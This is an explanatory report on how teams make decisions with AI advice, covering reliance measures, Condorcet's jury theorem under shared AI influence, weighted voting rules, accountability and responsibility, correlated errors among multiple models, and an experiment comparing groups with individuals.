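# How Teams Govern Decisions Made with AI: Collective Judgment, Consensus Rules and Shared Accountability

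## What changes when a team rather than one person decides with AI?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a score, a recommendation or an argument, and people make the final choice. Most research on these decisions studies individuals, who each read a case, see the system's recommendation and choose. But groups make many of these decisions. Child protection teams, screening radiologists, tumour boards (the panels of specialists who plan a cancer patient's treatment) and project teams spread over several offices all have to turn several opinions into one decision, and the same software may have shaped all of those opinions.

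Suppose a charitable foundation asks five reviewers whether to fund a community clinic. Two work in Lisbon, two in Warsaw and one in Toronto. An AI system has scored the application 41 out of 100 and recommends rejection. One Lisbon reviewer read the application and liked it before the score arrived. Both Warsaw reviewers saw the score before reading it. The Toronto reviewer knows that the applicant once ran a similar clinic well, a fact missing from the file, but by the time she starts work it is mid-afternoon in Warsaw and the others have been exchanging messages since the morning. The foundation turns the clinic down. The applicant asks why, and it is not obvious which reviewer should reply, or whether any of them could tell how much the score contributed.

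### One person and one recommendation

The situation researchers know best has one reviewer instead of five. She reads the application, forms a view, sees the AI's recommendation, and then either keeps her view or changes it. She answers for the result because the decision was hers. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" receives advice and must decide what to do with it. They first used it to study advice from other people. Experiments with an AI as the adviser surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

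Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer before seeing any advice, so that the researchers could see who changed their answer. Participants were also lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the experiments. The last step of the model, in which the person stays in control and bears responsibility for the final decision, is therefore mostly an assumption, because crowd workers rarely have to justify an answer to anyone.

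Decisions made with AI can go wrong through overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, or underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Good use of the AI | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Good use of one's own judgment |

The table is less simple than it looks because researchers disagree about what counts as overreliance. If the reviewer would have wrongly rejected the clinic anyway, and the AI also recommends rejection, she may have relied on it too much or just made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis list all eight combinations of a right or wrong first view, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. An older convention counts every wrong decision that matches wrong advice as overreliance. A newer one,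 from 2023, labels only the four combinations in which the first view and the advice differ, because an observer can see whether the advice influenced the decision only in those cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the newer convention, on the grounds that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) puts the same idea into a formula. A decision-maker's reliance level is

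γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H),

where a is the final choice, y_AI the AI's recommendation and y_H the human one (in the one-person model, her own first view). Say the reviewer disagrees with the AI on 40 yes-or-no applications and ends up adopting its recommendation on 24. Her γ is 0.6. Whether that is good depends on which 24. If the AI was right on exactly 24 of the 40, she may have picked out every one of them, or she may have followed it on all 16 of its errors and on only 8 of the cases it had right. Both patterns give 0.6.

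People are generally not very good at telling right AI advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

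### What the other four reviewers bring back

When a team decides with AI, it matters who sees the advice and when. If all five reviewers write down a judgment before the score appears, the foundation has five separate readings of the application to compare with the AI's. If they all see the score of 41 first, one misleading number can pull them in the same direction. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and their five judgments contain less information than five independent ones would. The score might also go only to the chair, in which case the others learn only what she chooses to pass on.

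What members tell each other also matters, most of all in what group researchers call a hidden profile, a task in which the best option shows only if members pool facts that each of them holds alone. If all five reviewers know the same three discouraging facts about the clinic, and each also knows one encouraging fact that the others don't, every reviewer judging alone sees a weak application. Together they hold five points in its favour and three against. The AI's score, computed from the shared file, can reflect only the shared facts, and what the Toronto reviewer knows will count only if she brings it up and the others take it in.

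The team also needs a decision rule, which is a way to turn its members' judgments into one decision. Suppose that after discussion three reviewers want to fund the clinic and two do not. The clinic is funded under majority rule but not if the vote must be unanimous. If the foundation has named one reviewer as the decider, her choice settles it. Consensus requires an agreement that every member accepts, reached by discussion rather than by counting votes, so these reviewers would have to go on talking. Some breast screening programmes work in roughly this way. Their radiologists hold a consensus meeting to discuss a flagged patient and decide whether to call her back. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observe that most current systems leave people to validate, override or defer to a recommendation. They add that more participants bring complementary abilities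 but make it harder to resolve different positions into a single outcome.

The decision rule affects what counts as a team's reliance on an AI. The formula for γ needs a single initial human view, but a team of five may start with differing views. Suppose the members favour funding by three to two before they see the AI's advice to reject, and then two change their minds, so that the team opposes funding by four to one. Under majority rule, the team moved from "fund" to "reject" and so followed the advice. If funding requires unanimity, the team's initial position was already "reject", the same as the AI's, and by the newer convention there is no reliance to measure. Any experiment that compares the reliance of groups with that of individuals has to define the team's initial view before it can report a number.

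### Place, time and knowledge

The foundation's reviewers are a distributed team, a group that decides together but whose members are separated by location, working hours or knowledge. A team can have one of these separations without the others.

Location is the most familiar way in which teams differ. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a standard classification from team psychology. Members of a colocated team can easily talk face to face, members of a distributed team communicate mostly by computer, and a mixed team has some of each. The clinic's reviewers are a mixed team, with two pairs and one person alone.

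When team members work at different hours, some speak first and others read a discussion that their colleagues have already shaped. This would affect the Toronto reviewer even if she had an excellent video connection. Members may also see the AI's score at different stages of their own thinking.

Knowledge is distributed in a team when its members know different things, wherever they are located. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of group decisions with a language model as facilitator, draws on research into deciding "under conditions of distributed knowledge", for which the hidden profile is the classic test. A tumour board meeting in one room has distributed knowledge because the surgeon and the pathologist know different things about the patient, whereas five reviewers in five countries don't if all they know is what they read in the same file.

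Readers need to check how a study defines "colocated". When Hughes and Habli classified experiments, they found "physical distribution" hard to apply to software, so they recorded whether the human and the AI shared a room or environment. Their "colocated" label therefore does not indicate whether the human members sat together.

### Who answers, who is to blame and who pays

When the applicant asks for reasons, she is asking the foundation to account for its decision. The definition of accountability used here comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is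 only volunteering information. Publishing the score and the minutes would not make the foundation accountable, because openness does not guarantee that any particular body will examine them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, still starts from Bovens and places accountability among the most invoked and least precisely used ideas in AI governance.

When a group makes a decision, the hard part is identifying who acted. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation itself to account (here, the foundation), hold the person at the top to account for everyone below, make any one member answer for the whole group, or ask each member to answer for their own part. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate. He thinks making one member answer for everyone is hard to reconcile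 with modern ideas of guilt, except in small collegiate bodies, which might well describe the five reviewers. But judging each person's part requires a record of who contributed what, and Turchi and colleagues warn that contributions become difficult to track once a decision emerges from many exchanges between people and an AI.

The AI cannot be accountable for a decision in the team's place. An agent is accountable only if a forum can obtain information from it, discuss that information with it and sanction it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds that today's AI too often allows none of these.

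Responsibility, unlike accountability, means deserving blame or credit for an outcome. A director may have to account for a rejection that was not her fault, and a careless reviewer may deserve blame even if nobody asks him to answer for his work. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of the word. An actor may have helped to cause an outcome, may have had tasks or duties attached to a role, may be open to legal sanction, or may be morally responsible. The scoring system can be responsible in the first two senses, because it can help to cause the clinic's rejection and it has a task. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be legally or morally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise.

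Responsibility for a decision made with AI falls on people and institutions, and sometimes perhaps on nobody. A responsibility gap is an outcome for which no individual meets the conditions of responsibility. Theories of collective responsibility disagree about how a group as such might then bear it. "Diffusion of responsibility" has two unrelated meanings. In formal theory it means that several people are responsible for one outcome, while psychologists use it for the tendency of each person to feel less responsible because others are involved.

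Finally, liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of harm, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and extends the rule to AI and other software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line, according to the law firm Covington (2025). *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the example, the deployer would most naturally be the foundation, not the five people who read its files.

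People often use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* treats the three terms as closely related but different, and notes that their meanings vary across cultures and languages. According to Bovens, for example, French, German and Portuguese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and do not separate it from "responsibility". The two reviewers in Lisbon might therefore agree to be "responsible" for the decision without agreeing to what their colleague in Toronto understood by the word.

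### How often "team" means one person and one AI

Much of the research on human-AI teaming studies individuals rather than groups. Hughes and Habli collected 53 experimental papers that used the term, from searches up to April 2025, and counted 58 team make-ups in them. Of these, 34 consisted of one human and one AI. The next most common make-up, two humans with one AI, occurred seven times. In 18 studies, the human accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation and made the final decision, an arrangement also known as the judge-advisor model.

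*Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, an audit published by Shi, Wang and colleagues in September 2026, shows how this affects attempts to summarize the field. The auditors started with 419 titles and abstracts and chose 86 papers to read in full, deliberately covering a wide range of settings. Based on abstracts and other surface information, 74 of the 86 looked like core empirical evidence, but only 38 of those still did after a full reading. Of the other 36, 16 could help explain a mechanism but had no direct evidence for the claim at issue, 12 were background or theory, and in eight the auditors could not tell who had worked with whom. Four of the 12 papers first judged borderline moved into the core.

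The audit found 27 pairs of one human and one AI, and 23 teams of several human peers. Terms such as "teamwork", "collaboration" or "coordination" did not reliably separate the two groups, since they appeared in the reported outcomes and claims for 14 of the 27 pairs and 20 of the 23 teams. For example, in one medical study, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams alongside an AI agent. Both studies are about clinicians and AI, but only the intensive care study can show whether colleagues speak up to one another. A review that pooled them as evidence on "clinical teamwork" would be using a result about individual doctors to support a claim about groups.

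Shi and colleagues also gave the papers' surface information to two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to sort the studies. The models correctly identified 19 to 21 of the 27 pairs but only 11 to 13 of the 23 human teams. The task was harder because abstracts were available for fewer than half of the papers, but a reader who skims titles has similarly little information.

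The auditors picked their papers for variety, so the counts of 27 and 23 don't show how common each arrangement is. The Hughes and Habli review is a better guide to that, at least for experiments that carry the label. The coding was also difficult. When two people independently coded the same paper, they agreed on the human arrangement only about half the time before a lead author resolved the differences.

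The audit's most awkward finding for the study of groups is that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Some of the other 66 are one-person studies or background papers, where the omission matters less. But in a study of several people, readers need to know who saw the output to tell whether the members judged a case separately or all started from the same score.

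## When do several human judgments still add accuracy if everyone has seen the same AI advice?

It matters who saw the AI's output because the best-known argument for letting a group decide, the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, assumes that members do not all make the same mistakes. The theorem applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right in a very large group.

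For an odd number of members n, Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give the probability of a correct majority as

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i members are right. Suppose each of the foundation's five reviewers is right about 70% of applications. Their majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

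10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

So five people who are each wrong three times in ten are together wrong about once in six.

The theorem applies only to questions with a right or wrong answer, such as whether the clinic will still be treating patients in three years. It probably doesn't apply to whether the foundation ought to prefer clinics to schools. Members can differ in accuracy, and a large group needs only an average accuracy above one half. Three people who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% by majority. Arrhenius and Markström contrast them with a trio whose accuracies are 100%, 100% and 10%. That trio has the same average, but its majority is always right, solely because two of its members are infallible.

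Independence is much harder to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even if the voters never speak to each other, because they may all be influenced by the same witness, the same training or the same hot room. A secret ballot stops members from swaying one another but doesn't remove these common causes. An AI score that everybody reads is also a common cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, treats it as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source.

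### Five reviewers and one score

Let the AI be right 80% of the time, which makes it better than any of the reviewers. Each reviewer sees its recommendation and, with probability 0.6, adopts it whatever she thought herself. Otherwise she votes as she would have done without it. (The 0.6 is the reliance level γ from the one-person model.)

When the AI is right, a reviewer is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. When the AI is wrong, she is right only if she ignores it and judges correctly, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Each reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.76, six percentage points higher than without the advice.

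The AI advice has made the panel less accurate. If each member has a 0.88 chance of being right when the AI is right and a 0.28 chance when it is wrong, Condorcet's formula gives a majority that is right 98.6% of the time in the first case and 13.8% in the second. The average is 81.6%, about two points below what the same five people achieved without AI. Five independent people, each right 76% of the time, would have reached 90.7%.

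| Probability of copying the AI | One reviewer | Majority of five | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 83.7% | near 100% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 84.8% | near 100% |
| 0.4 | 74% | 83.6% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 76% | 81.6% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 78% | 80.3% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Individual accuracy rises with each row of the table, while the panel's accuracy rises slightly with light copying, then falls back as copying increases. An organisation that measured its reviewers one at a time would see the individual improvement but miss the panel's decline.

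The last column drops suddenly because a very large group ends up with whichever option its average member favours. If π is the probability that a reviewer copies the AI, each reviewer is right with probability (1 − π) × 0.7 when the AI is wrong. A very large group can therefore correct the AI only if this probability is above one half, which requires π to be below 1 − 0.5/0.7 = 2/7, or about 29%. If reviewers copy more often than that, the group is right exactly when the AI is right, and adding members slightly lowers accuracy. With π at 0.6, five reviewers reach 81.6%, nine reach 81.4%, and 101 reach 80.0%, the accuracy of the AI alone.

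Voting theorists studied this as the "opinion leader" problem long before AI advisers existed. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) traces the model to Boland, Proschan and Tong, who assumed that the leader was exactly as accurate as the voters. Goodin and Spiekermann later dropped that assumption and found where the theorem fails. Karge's version of the threshold is Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the margin by which voters deciding on their own favour the right option over the wrong one. Here Δp is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the threshold is again 2/7. It does not depend on the leader's accuracy. If people copy the AI more often than this threshold, a better AI raises the maximum accuracy their group can reach, but adding people still cannot raise accuracy beyond that maximum.

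Karge also expresses copying as a correlation between votes. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π², the square of the copying rate. A copying rate of 2/7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08, which most people would consider negligible.

Theorists have tried to preserve the theorem by applying it separately to each set of circumstances. In the example, the five votes are independent again if we consider only cases where the AI is wrong. But the theorem then requires each reviewer to be right more than half the time in those cases too, and each is right in only 28% of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between these two requirements. The more shared causes an analyst holds fixed to make votes independent, the more likely it is that some of those circumstances mislead nearly everyone.

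The reviewers may not notice any of this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats her own evidence and the AI's as independent when they partly overlap, and so counts the overlap twice. A reviewer could make the same mistake when she hears four colleagues agree with her, if several of them are repeating the AI's score.

In practice, the damage depends on how selectively people copy the AI, and they are somewhat selective. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 individual decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first view, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. With the accuracies used above, five reviewers who copied at these rates would be right 87.7%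 of the time by majority vote, well above what they would reach without AI. The loss in the example occurs because the reviewers copy heavily and cannot tell when the AI is wrong. Whether people copy more or less in a group is a separate empirical question.

Learning from AI can also lead people to make the same errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. AI help during training made the novices more accurate, but it was associated with more shared errors than AI help during the diagnostic work itself. In the second experiment, novices who had used the AI in an earlier round of diagnoses shared fewer errors once they worked without it. Exposure to the same AI therefore does not always make people's errors more alike, and the timing seems to matter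 a good deal.

### Adding the AI after the votes

Now suppose the reviewers vote before they see the score, and the foundation must decide how much weight to give the AI's recommendation as a sixth vote. For independent voters of known accuracy, the best rule gives each voter a weight equal to the log-odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). Nitzan and Paroush showed this in 1982, as Berend and Kontorovich recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). A reviewer's weight is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and the AI's is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the AI counts for about 1.6 reviewers and can overturn a vote of three to two but not four to one.

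The reliability of each kind of vote explains the rule. Opposing votes from equally good reviewers cancel in pairs, so a three-to-two vote is exactly as trustworthy as one reviewer's opinion.

| Vote among five independent reviewers | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A team should therefore use an AI that is right 80% of the time only to settle close votes. At least four of the five reviewers are right in 52.8% of cases. Another 44.1% of cases split three to two, and the AI picks the right side in 80% of those. The team's decision is then right in 88.1% of cases, compared with 81.6% when the same people saw the same AI's advice first and copied it heavily.

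The table also shows when the reviewers' votes stop improving accuracy. An AI with an accuracy above 92.7% should overrule a four-to-one vote. At 95%, only a unanimous panel should be able to overrule the AI, and the combination is right 95.6% of the time, 0.6 points more than the AI alone. Above about 98.6%, the optimal rule ignores the reviewers even when all five agree. The accuracy of their votes then no longer justifies convening them, though the foundation might still want people who can explain a rejection to the applicant or who know something missing from the file.

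This assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the reviewers'. If all its errors fell on cases that split the panel three to two, the AI would still be right 80% of the time, but the combined rule would be right only 76.9% of the time, and the foundation would do better to ignore the AI.

In practice, human and AI errors overlap to some extent. Berger and colleagues used their datasets to simulate an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. It beat ordinary AI advice by 4.45 percentage points on average, but did about 12 points worse on the cases the AI got wrong. When the first person rightly disagreed with the AI on these cases, the tiebreaker sided with the first person only 47% of the time, even though neither had seen the AI's answer. The same cases were hard for people and for the AI, and no rule about who sees what can remove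 this correlation.

The foundation also does not know the 70% and 80% figures and has to estimate them from past decisions. Berend and Kontorovich show that, in the standard frequentist framework, no rule built on estimated accuracies is optimal in the way the log-odds rule is. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proposes that voters learn their own reliability from feedback and abstain when they doubt it. That addresses the problem of weak voters, but the guarantee still requires everyone's private judgments to be independent.

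### Physicians and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested what happens when human and AI judgments are made separately and then pooled. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 physician diagnoses from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and trainees work through patient cases, and gave the same cases to five language models. The physicians did not confer with the models or with each other, and the researchers formed the mixed groups only by calculation.

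The researchers pooled the diagnoses by weighted vote. Each physician or model named one diagnosis or a ranked list. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. These points were then multiplied by a weight based on the source's accuracy. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians all shared one because many of them had seen only a handful of cases.

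Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Still, adding one physician improved every model. Adding a model improved nearly every group of physicians, and groups gained more from either of the two best models than from another physician. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, generally helped a little.

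Mixed groups did best because physicians and models missed different diagnoses. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. The models found the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that a single physician had missed, but in only 17% to 32% of the cases that a group of five had missed. The models also agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both diagnoses were wrong.

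Pooling is unusually effective in diagnosis because there are so many possible answers. The terminology that Zöller and colleagues used to match answers lists more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers scatter while right ones match. The foundation has only two options, so any two reviewers who are wrong about the clinic give the same wrong answer. A mixed panel would probably gain less there than in diagnosis.

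The size of the gain is uncertain even in medicine. Editors had picked the cases partly for their teaching value, and the researchers regard the improvement as a likely upper bound for real clinics. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large, all released in 2023 or early 2024 and several generations old by the end of 2026. The best of the five gained the least from adding physicians. Newer models probably leave fewer missed diagnoses for a physician to catch, but we can't estimate how many from this study.

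### Several AIs, few opinions

A team worried about relying on one AI might consult several. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much this helps, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

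Kohli turns the overlap into an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine models are worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind can never bring the total above about 2.6. The formula works for people as well: the votes of the five reviewers who copied the AI with probability 0.6 have a correlation of 0.32, which also makes them worth about 2.2 independent voters.

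When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Part of this gap may come from how Kohli defined the correct answer, which was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, because some of the sentences are ambiguous. But the results were similar for legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

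Better models may still make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Pooling models can still help. In the diagnosis study, the combined models beat each single model at listing five possibilities, and roughly matched the best one when only the first answer counted. A team can also change the number of votes it requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) estimated a model of such committees from 174,384 votes by 28 language models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Because the models share errors, a majority vote keeps some error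 rate however many models are added. But setting the approval threshold by how serious each kind of mistake is, instead of using a simple majority, reduced the study's measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50.

A person who consults several AIs sees only how their answers split. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates what split to expect if the advisers are independent. Some disagreement is normal. With 20 advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of them. A narrow majority is less reliable, however. With 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

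In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, panels with correlated errors split less often than independent panels, and their members were all wrong together more often. A panel of similar models can therefore agree more often than an independent panel while being less reliable.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers. They recruited 348 people online in Japan. Each person worked alone on 50 cases of a single task, predicting either a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote the explanations.

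Before any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. In the income task, they were right 70.6% of the time with one AI and 73.7% with three. They were also more accurate with three AIs than with one in the dating task, but the number of advisers made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any of the three tasks. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not change accuracy.

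Agreement among the AIs had a much stronger effect than their number. In the income task with three AIs, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three AIs recommended it, and 46% of the time when only two did. Unanimity also increased overreliance. Participants who had started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when two AIs were wrong, and 21% of the time when all three were.

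Participants switched to the AI majority's answer less often when one of the five AIs dissented. The switch rate fell from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views for this reason. But in the reoffending task, participants who had first disagreed with the AIs also ended up right less often, in 37% of cases instead of 67%. The researchers did not assign agreement at random, so part of that drop may be because the AIs disagreed on harder cases.

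When the five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, and participants became less confident in two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. But some loss of confidence was reasonable, because a three-to-two majority of equally accurate, independent advisers is no more likely to be right than a single adviser.

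## Do groups follow AI advice more than individuals do?

The five-reviewer calculation assumed that each reviewer copied the AI as often in a group as alone. Few experiments have tested that assumption, and their results conflict. Aviation psychologists had already asked much the same question about cockpit automation, but Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct comparison of groups and individuals advised by the same AI model, in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* The groups followed the AI more than the individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

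### Predicting who will reoffend

Chiang and colleagues recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. For each case, participants saw eight facts about a real defendant from Broward County, Florida, including age, race and criminal record. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used. They practised on eight cases with feedback, which let them see the AI make mistakes, and then decided six more without feedback, earning 40 cents per right answer.

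Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups, which discussed each case in a text chatroom and could not move on until every member had selected the same answer. The researchers wanted groups of three, but 43 groups lost a member and continued as pairs. Assignment was not perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 solo participants had waited for a group that never formed. Still, solo and group participants performed similarly in the practice round.

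| | Individuals | Groups | Gap in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% | 0.5 | < 0.001 |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (underreliance) | 37% | 24% | 0.4 | 0.009 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (overreliance) | 53% | 68% | 0.4 | 0.010 |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% | 0.1 | 0.452 |
| Confidence after rightly rejecting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 | 0.3 | 0.047 |

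The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if groups and individuals did not really differ. Chiang and colleagues used Welch's t-tests throughout and corrected the p-values for underreliance, overreliance and confidence because each of these measures used only part of the data.

Groups' extra reliance on the AI helped on some cases and hurt on others, so they were not significantly more accurate than individuals overall. They were 13 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. At these rates, groups do better than individuals whenever the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would have put groups about seven points ahead. The experiment was also too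 small to rule out a modest difference in accuracy. The observed gain of 2.5 points is compatible with a true difference anywhere between a four-point loss and a nine-point gain.

Chiang and colleagues had to use the older convention of counting every match with the AI as reliance, because participants did not answer the six cases before seeing the prediction. But in a pilot without AI advice, people agreed with COMPAS only 42.3% of the time, so natural agreement cannot account for the 60% and 73%.

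Groups and individuals were about equally confident overall. Individuals became less confident when they went against the AI, but groups did not. As a result, groups were significantly more confident than individuals only in cases where they had rightly rejected the AI's prediction. Discussion did not significantly improve people's understanding of which facts about a defendant influenced the AI.

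Groups did significantly better than individuals on only one of the three main fairness measures, the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants. Individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 points below their accuracy for white defendants. Groups were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of white defendants, a much smaller gap (p = 0.028). This difference would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after a correction for testing three measures. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other two measures, which were how often participants predicted that Black and white defendants would reoffend, and how they treated pairs of profiles that were identical except for race.

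Afterwards, participants learned what each defendant had done and divided the credit or blame on a pie chart. Solo participants split it between themselves and the AI, and group members split it between themselves, their teammates and the AI. Chiang and colleagues called this a measure of accountability, but as this report uses the terms, it is closer to responsibility, since nobody had to justify anything. To compare the two conditions, the researchers divided each share by what an equal split would give (a half for individuals, a third for groups).

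Credit was measured in equal shares, where 1 is an even split among everyone involved, including the AI. For correct decisions, individuals gave themselves 1.10 shares and the AI 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and the AI 0.96. Both differences between individuals and group members were significant, and they came mainly from cases where the AI had been right. Blame for wrong decisions did not differ significantly. Groups gave the AI more credit only when credit was measured in equal shares. As a plain percentage, the AI's credit fell from about 45% with individuals to 32% in groups, because group members also credited their teammates. The tests also treated each person's several answers as independent observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

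### Starting points and tiebreakers

The chat logs may help explain why groups agreed with the AI so often. Every chatroom opened with an automatic message stating the AI's prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it, though some never mentioned it. Some members cited the prediction to support a view they had reached from the defendant's record, and others reposted it so that nobody would forget it.

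Other groups used the AI to break ties. In one, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, another thought he would not, and a third wrote: "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." In another group, a member leaned towards the AI's prediction that a defendant would reoffend, but someone else objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile. The others quickly gave way. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member is sure it is wrong. They give examples of each pattern but do not report how often it occurred.

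Tie-breaking could explain the whole difference, even if no one defers to the AI more in a group than alone. Suppose each group member independently follows the AI in 60% of cases, as the solo participants did. Groups of three deciding by majority would then follow it in 65% of cases. Pairs would split in 48% of cases, and if they settled every split in the AI's favour, they would follow it in 84%. Across the 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, the average would be 74%, and Chiang and colleagues observed 73%. The same calculation gives 77% when the AI is right and 65% when it is wrong, close to the observed 76% and 68%.

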